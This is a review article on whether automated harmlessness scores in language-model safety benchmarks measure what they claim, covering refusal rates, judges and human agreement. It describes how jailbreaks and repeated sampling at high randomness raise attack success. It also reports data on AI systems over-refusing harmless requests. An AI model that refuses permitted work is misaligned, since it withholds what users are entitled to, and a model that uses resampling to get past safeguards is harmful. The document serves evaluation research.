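# Construct Validity of Automated Harmlessness Scores in Language Model Safety Benchmarks

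## How harmlessness scores are made and what validity means

A safety benchmark for language models is a set of prompts with a rule for grading the responses. Most of the prompts request something a model should withhold, such as instructions for building a weapon, and the result is a percentage or an average grade. A harmlessness score is any automated score of this kind that is meant to measure how free of harm a model's responses are. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models and to judge whether a new training method works. A single run can produce thousands of responses, so software grades them and people read a sample at most.

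A harmlessness score has construct validity if it measures the attribute it is meant to measure, which is called the construct. The term comes from psychology, where testers in the 1950s needed a way to defend tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. For a safety benchmark, the construct might be a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests or its tendency not to help with them. These differ because a model can fail to help without refusing.

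### From prompts to a number

In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps on a small scale to measure how often several open models refuse harmful requests before and after treatment to remove hazardous knowledge. They took harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and AdvExtent, and added jailbreaks, which are text written to get around a model's training to refuse. A program then searched each response for 24 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I refuse", and counted the response as a refusal if it contained at least one. The refusal rate is the share of responses with a match. It was 79.6% for the untreated version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta.

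Each step involves a choice that can change the result, beginning with the choice of prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, discusses the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a scorer finds that the model complied. The chapter treats an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a model misbehaves on a prompt drawn from a particular population. ASRs from different populations therefore estimate different quantities. Some prompts do not belong in any population of harmful requests. The chapter cites Chouldechova and colleagues (2026), who found a request for tips on using adult dating apps categorized as harmful content.

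Before collecting responses, the tester must decide how much randomness to allow in the model's choice of words, whether the model may reason at length before it answers, and whether a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) precedes the user's message. An automated procedure called the scorer then labels or grades each response. If it gives grades, the tester either sets a cut-off above which a response counts as harmful or averages the grades. Li and colleagues averaged the grades from a second scorer, which rates harm from 1 to 5. Models that behave very differently can have the same average, however. A model that gives mild, general answers and scores 2 on every prompt has the same mean as a model that refuses three prompts out of four, scoring 1 each time, and complies fully with the fourth, scoring 5.

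The last step, averaging over prompts, can produce very different scores depending on how success is counted for each prompt. One tester may sample a single response to each prompt, while another samples many and counts the attack as successful if any of them is harmful. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, Chouldechova and colleagues took plain harmful prompts with no jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high randomness setting. Under the any-success rule, they reached an ASR of 83%, which is competitive with elaborate jailbreaks.

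### Four kinds of scorer

Phrase matching, which produced the 79.6% figure, is the simplest scorer. It takes little compute and always gives the same response the same score, but it does not account for meaning. The list that Li and colleagues used includes "However", "illegal" and "It's important to", all of which also appear in compliant answers.

A judge is a general-purpose language model that grades a response using the request and a written rubric. In the rubric that Li and colleagues adapted, a response gets grade 1 if it declines or steers the conversation elsewhere, and grade 5 if it fulfils the request without any deviation. The grades in between depend on how general the information is and whether it comes with warnings. The rubric refers throughout to OpenAI's usage guidelines, although the tested models were from the Llama and Qwen families.

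A safety classifier is a model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates two, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Whether text counts as unsafe depends on the policy being applied, so a classifier built for one company's rules can mislabel text under another's.

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and gives each response a single number. The number has no natural zero, so it becomes informative when compared with the number for another response to the same prompt.

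Suppose a user has lost the key to a garden shed and asks how to get the padlock off. The model replies that bolt cutters will cut through most cheap padlocks in seconds, and adds, "However, if you rent the shed, ask the landlord first." Both the request and the reply are harmless. The four scorers could plausibly return the following.

| Scorer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Refusal | The reply contains "However" |
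| Judge with the 1–5 rubric | 5, the most harmful grade | Every grade presupposes a request that breaks policy, and this reply grants the request in full |
| Safety classifier | Safe | No category in its policy covers a person's own padlock |
| Reward model | 1.8 | The reply beats a curt one at 0.6 and loses to a fuller one at 2.4 |

Depending on the scorer, a benchmark would count this reply as over-refusal (refusing a harmless request), a serious safety failure, or nothing of interest. Scorers also disagree, more mildly, on real data. When Li and colleagues retrained their treated copies of Qwen2.5-3B to see whether the harmful behaviour returned, a rival method had a higher refusal rate than their own (89.5% against 88.6%) but a worse average harm grade (1.38 against 1.35). The gaps are small, but the choice of scorer determines which method ranks higher.

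### How often a scorer is wrong

To count a scorer's errors, testers need labels they trust, usually from human raters. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful responses that the scorer flags as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags as harmful. Suppose raters have labelled 1,000 responses and found 100 of them harmful. A scorer with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% flags 90 of the 100 harmful responses and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, is only 50%.

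These errors pass straight into the benchmark result. If α is the true rate of harmful responses, the formula in Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter gives the expected measurement:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

With the scorer above, a model whose true rate is 10% gets a measured ASR of 18%, and a model whose true rate is 1% gets 10.8%. The first model is ten times as likely as the second to give a harmful response, but its measured ASR is less than twice as high. When harmful responses are rare, as they normally are for a well-trained model, false alarms make up most of the measured ASR. The calculation also assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on both models. If one model's phrasing sets off more false alarms, two equally safe models will receive different scores.

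Raw agreement with human raters is a poor summary of all this. The scorer in the example agrees with the raters on 900 responses out of 1,000, but so would a scorer that called every response harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two independent labellers would reach if each kept its own overall rate of labelling responses harmful. The scorer flags 18% of responses and the raters flag 10%, so chance agreement is 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.756, and kappa is 0.144 / 0.244, or about 0.59. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a scorer that labels everything harmless gets 0. Kappa depends on the share of harmful responses in the sample, so values from data sets with different shares are hard to compare.

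### The scores in a 2026 system card

Developers publish harmlessness scores in system cards, the documents that report the tests on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts to which the response "did not facilitate the requested harm". The prompts span 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran them without the further safeguards it applies in production, both through the API (the interface for software developers) with no system prompt and on claude.ai (the consumer product) with a near-final version of its system prompt.

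| Model | Harmless response rate, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% | 0.47% |

Fable 5.1 scores lower than Opus 5 in one setting and higher in the other, so which model appears more harmless depends on whether a page of instructions precedes the prompt.

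Anthropic attributes the API gap mainly to requests about illegal substances, and this explanation matters more for validity than the figures do. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then gave details on how to make an injection safer. Many such responses discouraged drug use, but the grader still flagged them for their procedural detail, because Anthropic keeps the grading "deliberately conservative" to see more kinds of failure. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it means that part of the gap reflects a decision about whether advice on reducing harm counts as harm. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a rate slightly below that of Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Harmlessness is a regular heading in these cards, and Mowshowitz (2026) also lists it in the contents of *Fable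 and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports a "safe completion rate", which depends on whether a model's response and actions break OpenAI's own safety policies. The prompts represent difficult conversations from real use, and OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly because the older tests had become too easy. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. A safe completion rate of 95% and a harmless response rate of 95% would therefore measure largely different things. Elsewhere, OpenAI uses a refusal rate as a headline figure. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refuses 59%. OpenAI says in the system card that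 it expects older models to score lower on another set of jailbreak prompts, because those prompts were designed to defeat them. If the cybersecurity prompts have a similar origin, part of the gap between Astra and Sol comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

### Reliability, and two threats to validity

The margins in Anthropic's table concern reliability, which is how consistent a score is across repeated runs, different samples of similar prompts, or repeated passes by the scorer. Classical test theory splits an observed score into a stable part and random error, and defines reliability as the stable part's share of the variance. A mistake that a scorer makes every time belongs to the stable part, so a score can be highly reliable without being valid. Phrase matching, for example, labels the same text identically on every pass, so it will always misclassify the padlock reply as a refusal.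 More prompts and more samples shrink the margin around a score but do not correct this kind of error.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced with contested concepts such as democracy or ideology. They separate four levels, adapting a framework by the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The background concept is the loose cluster of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, tied to things an observer can detect. The third level is the instruments, such as classifiers, rubrics and rules for combining grades, and the fourth is the measurements they produce. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might define it by a list of linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease,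 then count the patterns in each output and add up the counts.

Separating the definition of harmlessness from the scorer helps distinguish disagreements about what to measure from errors in measuring it. Whether safer-injection advice counts as facilitating harm is a dispute about the definition, and drug users, doctors and regulators have as much standing in it as engineers do. Improving the scorer won't settle it. The phrase matcher's errors on "However" are a measurement problem that engineers can fix. In most benchmarks, the definition exists only in the rubric or the classifier's training data, where outsiders have difficulty engaging with it, as Wallach and colleagues observe of machine learning generally.

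Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the two main threats to validity their usual names. Construct underrepresentation means that a test covers too little of the construct. A safety benchmark made only of blunt single requests misses users who work up to a harmful request over many messages. On child safety, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 99.90% for single requests on the API, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% (± 6) of longer conversations. Some of that difference comes from the grading, because a conversation offers many chances to fail and Anthropic grades it against a separate rubric. Even so, the single-request score alone gives a poor idea of how the model behaves when a user persists over many messages.

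The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that arise from something other than the construct. Stanford AIMS Lab gives over-refusal as the standard example. A model that declines to discuss any sensitive subject will score very well on a benchmark that counts only refusals of harmful requests, but some of its apparent robustness is unhelpfulness. The remedy is to include benign prompts on the same subjects, as Anthropic does, and to consider the refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts together. Length, tone and formatting may also affect a score, and benign prompts will not necessarily reveal this.

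### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists agree more on the threats to validity than on what validity is. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed attributes like anxiety, which have no gold standard to check a test against. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations with other constructs and with observable behaviour. A tester checks predictions derived from the network, and when one fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. For harmlessness, the predictions might be that scores rise after safety training, that they track the judgement of human raters, and that adding an apology to a harmful answer does not change its score. Messick (1989), in *Validity*, broadened validity into a single overall judgement about the inferences and actions that people base on scores, including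 the consequences of using them. If developers train models to refuse more because refusals raise the published score, that consequence is part of the judgement too. The common definition of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct, comes from this tradition. On this view, validity is a matter of degree and validation is never quite finished.

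Michael Kane, also working in educational measurement, proposed a more manageable approach. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) asks testers to write out the argument that leads from observed performance to intended use, then test its weakest steps. For the 94.67%, the argument would run roughly as follows: the grader labelled these responses correctly; the model would do about as well on other prompts from the same policy areas; it behaves with real users much as it does on test prompts; and the figure is therefore good enough to inform a decision about release. Each step needs its own support, so a developer who claims less needs less evidence. In Kane's terms, OpenAI withdraws the third step when it warns about ordinary traffic. The weakness of this approach in practice is that readers draw inferences the developer never defended, and a label like "harmless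 response rate" makes this more likely.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject both approaches as definitions. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. They treat everything else as evidence about validity or as a question about whether using the test is wise. Correlation alone does not make a test valid. Among children, for example, shoe size predicts reading ability very well but does not measure it. This account requires a theory of how the attribute produces the responses. Language models are in one respect better subjects for it than people, because an experimenter can alter a copy of a model and see whether the score changes accordingly.

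Harmlessness may also not be an attribute of a model at all. If refusing to help with weapons and refusing to help with harassment depend on unrelated tendencies, an average over 16 policy areas has no single cause. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, that average measures no particular attribute, though the score for each area might. Wallach and colleagues are more permissive, because their framework allows observable phenomena either to result from a concept or to define it. Kane could also accept the average as a useful index for a release decision if the argument for that use holds up. If two scorers agree closely only because both favour apologetic wording, Cronbach and Meehl would count the agreement as support until some other prediction failed, whereas Borsboom and colleagues would consider the scores invalid from the start, whatever they correlate with.

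Few benchmark papers choose among these accounts, but the existing evidence bears on all of them. Researchers have analyzed what the prompts and scoring rules cover, compared scorers with human raters, run experiments that change only the style of a response, and measured correlations between benchmarks. Some compare groups of models item by item to test for measurement invariance, which means that models equal on the construct get the same expected score regardless of their family. Fewer researchers have studied whether the scores predict anything outside the test.

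## What refusal rates count, and what they leave out

The most direct evidence about a test comes from reading it. For a safety benchmark, this means reading the prompts, a sample of the responses, and the rule that turns responses into a percentage. Psychologists say a test has content validity when its items cover the attribute in question and little else. Reading a benchmark often shows that its score cannot mean what its name suggests, but it cannot establish that the score is right.

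### Two reviews of benchmark design

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a small language model, and had 29 experts read what remained. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned a contested concept, such as harmlessness, one of the review's examples. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

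The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The experts' coding was also only moderately consistent, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.524 on 46 papers that two of them read. Alignment benchmarks make up just 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 papers.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, including tests of bias and of image models. It finds that 170 (81%) test only risks that the designers specified in advance, usually with fixed prompts, and 166 (79%) reduce the outcome to pass or fail. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model responds to a single message. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for those levels.

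Even a benchmark that grades responses on a finer scale can leave those distinctions out of its main result. AIR 2024, which Yu and colleagues examine as a case study, scores harmful compliance as 0, an ambiguous answer as 0.5 and a refusal as 1, but its main result is the share of responses that score 1. A model that refuses 80% of the prompts and answers the rest ambiguously therefore gets the same result as one that refuses the same share and complies fully with the rest.

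These counts describe the habits of a field. Whether a particular benchmark misleads depends on its items.

### Prompts that break no rule

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread 160 "harmful" prompts, ten in each of 16 categories, that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. Each prompt was supposed to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. In the published results, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of the prompts without any jailbreak, and another open model, Vicuna 7B, complied with 52%. In categories such as adult content, compliance reached 80% to 94%. Either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless. Some prompts plainly were harmless, including a request for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

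The political activities category matters most because Chu and colleagues drew a conclusion from it. They reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten prompts with OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would not violate it.

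A model that follows the policy perfectly answers the two clean prompts, so a scorer that counts every answer as a successful attack gives it an ASR of at least 20%. If the model also treats the seven borderline prompts as permissible, its ASR is 90%, and the benchmark would rank it among the least safe models although it never clearly broke a rule. The rereading covers only ten prompts and rests on the critics' own judgement. Other readers might sort the borderline cases differently, but that uncertainty is also a problem for a score that treats all ten prompts as violations.

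Even when the prompts are harmful, the mix of topics affects the refusal rate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, found that models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialized advice. At those rates, a benchmark with nine prompts about violent crime for every one about specialized advice would give an overall refusal rate of 90%. Reversing the proportions would give 52%.

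### Responses that are neither harmful nor refusals

Many scorers separate harmful responses from everything else, and "everything else" is a mixed group. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, sorted its contents. They gave ten models harmful requests along with the address of a web page that would help. A model could fetch the page and then answer, and a judge labelled the answer harmful or not. An automated audit then divided the non-harmful answers into four groups:

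- genuine refusals, which reject the task or offer a safe alternative;
- deflections, which decline because of difficulty with the language;
- failures, which are generic, confused or incoherent;
- answers that turn out to be at least partly harmful after all.

The audit covered 200 non-harmful answers from four small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) that had to respond in Chinese or Hindi. It classed 40.0% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as deflections or failures. In the six larger or proprietary models, genuine refusals made up 70.4% to 90.9% of the non-harmful answers in every language tested. A "not harmful" label therefore usually indicates a refusal in the stronger models, but more often an inability to do the task in the small ones.

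The exact split is uncertain because vague answers may deliberately withhold help and no human checked the audit's labels. If vague answers do not count as failures, the 51.5% drops to 34.5%. A separate comprehension test still supports the general picture. When asked to summarize each harmful request, the small models identified the goal in 99.2% of cases in English but in only 10.0% to 48.4% of cases in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In those four languages, their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%. Estimated refusals stayed near 25% of all answers, while failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. A harmlessness score would show the drop in harmful answers as an improvement in safety, even though the models had mainly understood less.

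Whether it is an error to count confused responses as safe depends on the construct. If the benchmark measures harmful output, confusion prevents harm as well as refusal does. If it measures a tendency to refuse, confusion is no evidence either way, and the protection may disappear in a more capable version of the model. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, reports deflections separately for this reason and warns that either rate alone can mislead.

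Scorers that look for refusals can mark safe responses as unsafe. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports low refusal rates for Anthropic's models on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts that a model should decline. The models had pointed users towards support resources without helping with the harmful request, and the classifier coded these responses as engagement.

Published definitions of refusal also conflict. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if its opening resembles a stock refusal, regardless of what follows. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it does not provide the requested information. A response that opens with a stock refusal and then provides the information would probably count as a refusal only under the first definition.

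| Response | Rule based on the opening | Rule based on the information |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line apology | Refusal | Refusal |
| An apology, then full instructions | Refusal | Compliance |
| A helpline number and no apology | Not a refusal | Refusal |
| Text that misreads the question | Not a refusal | Refusal |
| A general overview with no usable detail | Not a refusal | Probably compliance |

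### Safe answers that are not refusals

The last row of the table has become more important since OpenAI changed how it trains its models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the older approach as teaching a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. Two prompts requesting the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance show the weakness of this approach. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering calculation but refused the one that was worded more bluntly.

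Safe-completion training judges the output instead. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that omits operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response receives a safety grade *s* and a helpfulness grade *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a response's reward is its helpfulness score h multiplied by its safety score s. A full set of dangerous instructions with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe overview with useful alternatives gets 0.6 if h = 0.6 and s = 1. Training then pushes the model away from the bare refusal, which is the only one of the three responses that every refusal rate counts as a success.

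OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Reviewers who had not seen the company's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI was testing its own method, and the safety gap is small, but the results show that a model can become more helpful on risky prompts without becoming less safe. A benchmark based on refusal rates could easily score that change as a decline in safety.

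Independent ratings provide an example. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested two generations of models from four developers on 726 adversarial prompts, half of which included images. Annotators gave 82,256 harm ratings on a five-point scale and flagged "default refusals", which are generic replies that decline entirely. The figures below are shares of all ratings for each model.

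| Model | Default refusal | Other response, not at all harmful | Mildly or moderately harmful | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 17.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 73.0% | 21.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 79.5% | 14.7% | 4.4% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have about 81% of their ratings in the harmless category, but most of GPT-4o's harmless ratings were for outright refusals and almost none of Claude's were. The paper attributes Claude's low harm ratings to frequent refusals, which its own counts contradict. Some of Claude's other harmless responses may still be refusals with an explanation, since annotators flagged only generic refusals.

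Whether GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, looks safer than GPT-4o depends on the measure. It looks far less safe when judged by default refusals. It is somewhat worse on a pass/fail score that counts any harm as a failure, with 27% of its ratings above the lowest grade, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. It is better if only the two most severe grades count as failures. This pattern fits OpenAI's claim that safe-completion models fail less severely, but the two models differ in many other ways, and a different group of annotators rated each generation.

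### Refusals of harmless requests

A refusal rate on harmful prompts also leaves out how a model responds to harmless ones. Two models might each refuse 95 of 100 harmful prompts, but given 100 harmless prompts on the same subjects, the first might refuse 3 and the second 60. A benchmark with only harmful prompts would score them equally, even though the first makes 8 mistakes in 200 responses and the second makes 65.

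Two benchmarks measure how often models refuse harmless prompts. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Llama 2 refused that prompt, responding that it could not help harm any living being, "including a Python process". OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) contains a much larger set of harmless requests that sound risky.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used both, along with two data sets about demographic groups, to audit 21 open models. Two of the models they tested on OR-Bench resemble the pair in the two-model example. Llama-3-8B complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B with 0.16%, a difference well within the margin of error. On benign prompts, Llama refused 11.12% and Qwen 0.80%. Frequent refusal did not guarantee safety. Airavata-7B, a model developed for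 India, refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still complied with 11.70% of toxic ones.

Across all 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.032. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off remains possible, and Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that the two are effectively independent is too strong. The sample also mixes carefully trained models with some that do badly on both measures, which could hide a trade-off among the better ones. A safer conclusion is that neither rate can substitute for the other.

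Over-refusal tests also have content problems, because which model is more overcautious depends on the kind of harmless prompt. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B over-refuses more often than the European model Teuken-7B (11.12% against 4.62%). On XSTest the order reverses, with 4.22% for Llama and 11.11% for Teuken.

Benign prompts can also expose a faulty scorer. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested models on prompts disguised by an encoding. On harmful prompts, the jailbreak rate reported by the study's pass/fail judge was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate. On ordinary benign prompts, where no response could be a jailbreak, the judge still reported a jailbreak 61% to 70% of the time. It was detecting the absence of a refusal, which harmful prompts alone would not have revealed. The study also compares each model's refusal rate on encoded benign prompts with its rate on the same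 prompts in plain text. A 99% refusal rate on the encoded versions is alarming if the plain-text rate is 10%, but not if it is 95%.

### One try or many

Single-try and best-of-many success rates measure different quantities, as the earlier calculation with 392 attempts showed. That number comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. Huang and colleagues had reported that their jailbreak, which samples responses under many randomness settings, succeeded on 89% of prompts, while a rival method that appends an optimized string of text succeeded on 31%. But their method generated 392 responses per prompt (8 at each of 49 settings), from which a second model picked the most promising, while the rival method generated only one.

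To find out how much the counting rule contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 models and sampled 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest randomness settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily as randomness increased. More randomness made success less likely for many prompts but gave a small chance of success to prompts that had almost none at lower randomness.

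Two models can have the same average compliance rate on a single try but differ widely over repeated tries. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 prompts and never with the other 80. Its single-try rate is 20%, and so is its best-of-49 rate, the share of prompts it complies with at least once in 49 tries. A second model has a 20% chance of complying each time it is given any of the prompts. Its single-try rate is also 20%, but its best-of-49 rate is practically 100%, because the chance of 49 refusals in a row is 0.8⁴⁹, or about 1 in 56,000.

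The single-try rate is relevant to a person who sends a request once, and the best-of-many rate is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying and recognize a usable answer. Both are legitimate measures, but problems arise when a table lists them side by side or when a developer reports the single-try rate as evidence about such attackers.

### The case for a narrow claim

Refusal rates are still used despite this criticism, and for good reasons. They are easy to measure and more repeatable than the alternatives, because deciding whether a model declined is easier than deciding whether its answer does harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges from different model families label the same responses. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 across models, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge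 and 1.12% under the other. The judges disagreed mostly about responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims from evaluative ones. Reporting that a model refused 95% of 500 listed prompts, each tried once under stated settings, describes what happened. Calling the model safe, or safer than another, is an evaluative claim and needs an argument that the prompts and the counting rule suit that purpose. Yu and colleagues similarly recommend calling benchmark results observed frequencies rather than probabilities, because the figures measure resistance to specific prompts.

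The narrow claim has practical uses. Running the same list on every new version gives a developer an inexpensive way to notice a sudden drop in refusals. The developer still has to read the responses, because the GPT-5 figures show that such a drop need not mean more severe harm. A buyer who needs a customer-service model to decline certain requests may also want the refusal rate, provided it comes with a rate for harmless requests. But the claim holds only if the scorer labels refusals correctly, which human raters have to check.

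## How well automated scorers agree with human raters

Researchers usually check a scorer by having people label a few hundred responses from a benchmark and comparing those labels with the scorer's. Many recent studies report a Cohen's kappa between 0.6 and 0.8, which by convention counts as "substantial", and conclude that the scorer can replace human raters. A few report agreement barely above chance. Much of this difference comes from which responses the researchers chose to label.

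### What the studies report

In *IndicSafe*, one of the larger checks, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 6,000 prompts across 12 South Asian languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of them, balanced across languages, models and types of harm. Kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.64, close to the 0.67 among the annotators. It ranged from 0.71 for requests for harmful instructions to 0.56 for deliberately tricky prompts, and from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali.

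A judge can come close to human levels of agreement and still miss many unsafe responses. A kappa over four labels is hard to translate into mistakes about harm. The judge's instructions allowed an appropriate refusal to count as "safe" or as a "refusal", so the judge and an annotator could agree that a response was harmless and still choose different labels. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also read 400 responses for errors, which is more informative. They found 33 unsafe responses the judge had called safe and 15 harmless ones it had called unsafe. If the judge flagged about 19% of these 400, as it did across the whole benchmark, it caught roughly 60 of 93 unsafe responses and missed about a third.

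Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, test for subtler problems, such as flattering users or presenting a chatbot as a replacement for friends. On 90 responses, their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.71 with six annotators, against 0.76 between annotators. In a second study of 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine behaviours, Claude's kappa fell to 0.65 and the annotators' to 0.73. Agreement with annotators fell further for two other judges, from 0.72 to 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.60 to 0.44 for GPT-5.4. Agreement also varied widely between behaviours. Annotators agreed with each other about flattery 90% of the time, but the three judges agreed with them only 65% to 70% of the time. On invented personal details, Claude matched the annotators in 97.5% of comparisons.

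*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026), a study of jailbreaks in four Indian languages, reports the highest agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded responses from 1 to 5, and annotators graded 100 responses per language on the same scale. When grades of 3 and above were counted as unsafe, kappa ranged from 0.81 in Marathi to 1.00 in Punjabi. But the benchmark's attack success rate counts only grades of 4 and 5. Gemini counted more successful attacks than the annotators in every language, averaging 73% against their 67%. In Punjabi, it counted 72 successes and the annotators 68, despite the perfect kappa. Both Punjabi results can be correct only if the two calculations use different cut-offs or different labels, so the perfect kappa does not validate the published success rate.

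Some studies find that an automated judge agrees with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports this for two judges and three annotators on a balanced sample of 80 final responses, and *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports it for 100 randomly chosen responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that agreement depends heavily on the scorer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four scorers did little better than guessing.

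| Study | Scorer | Responses | How the sample was drawn | Share harmful | Agreement with humans | Agreement between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o | 3,000 | Balanced by language, model and type of harm | 19% of the full benchmark, by the judge's labels | κ 0.64 | κ 0.67 |
| Huang and colleagues, first study | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | Three groups of 30 | – | κ 0.71 | κ 0.76 |
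| Huang and colleagues, second study | Claude Opus 4.6 | 180 | 20 per behaviour | – | κ 0.65 | κ 0.73 |
| Mondal and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 400 | Random, 100 per language | 67% | κ 0.81 to 1.00 | – |
| *Chain of Risk* | Two judges | 80 | Balanced | – | κ 0.74 | κ 0.68 |
| *Intent Laundering* | One judge | 100 | Random | – | 90% of labels | 82% of labels |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 596 | Existing validation set, many attacks and models | About 45% | Precision 0.835, recall 0.974 | – |
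| Gao | Three small judges | 596 | The same set | About 45% | Precision 0.81 to 0.94, recall 0.06 to 0.65 | – |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Four scorers | 2,746 | Flagged by a fifth scorer, then balanced | 50% (about 22% before balancing) | Accuracy slightly above 50% | 95% on 90 reviewed labels |

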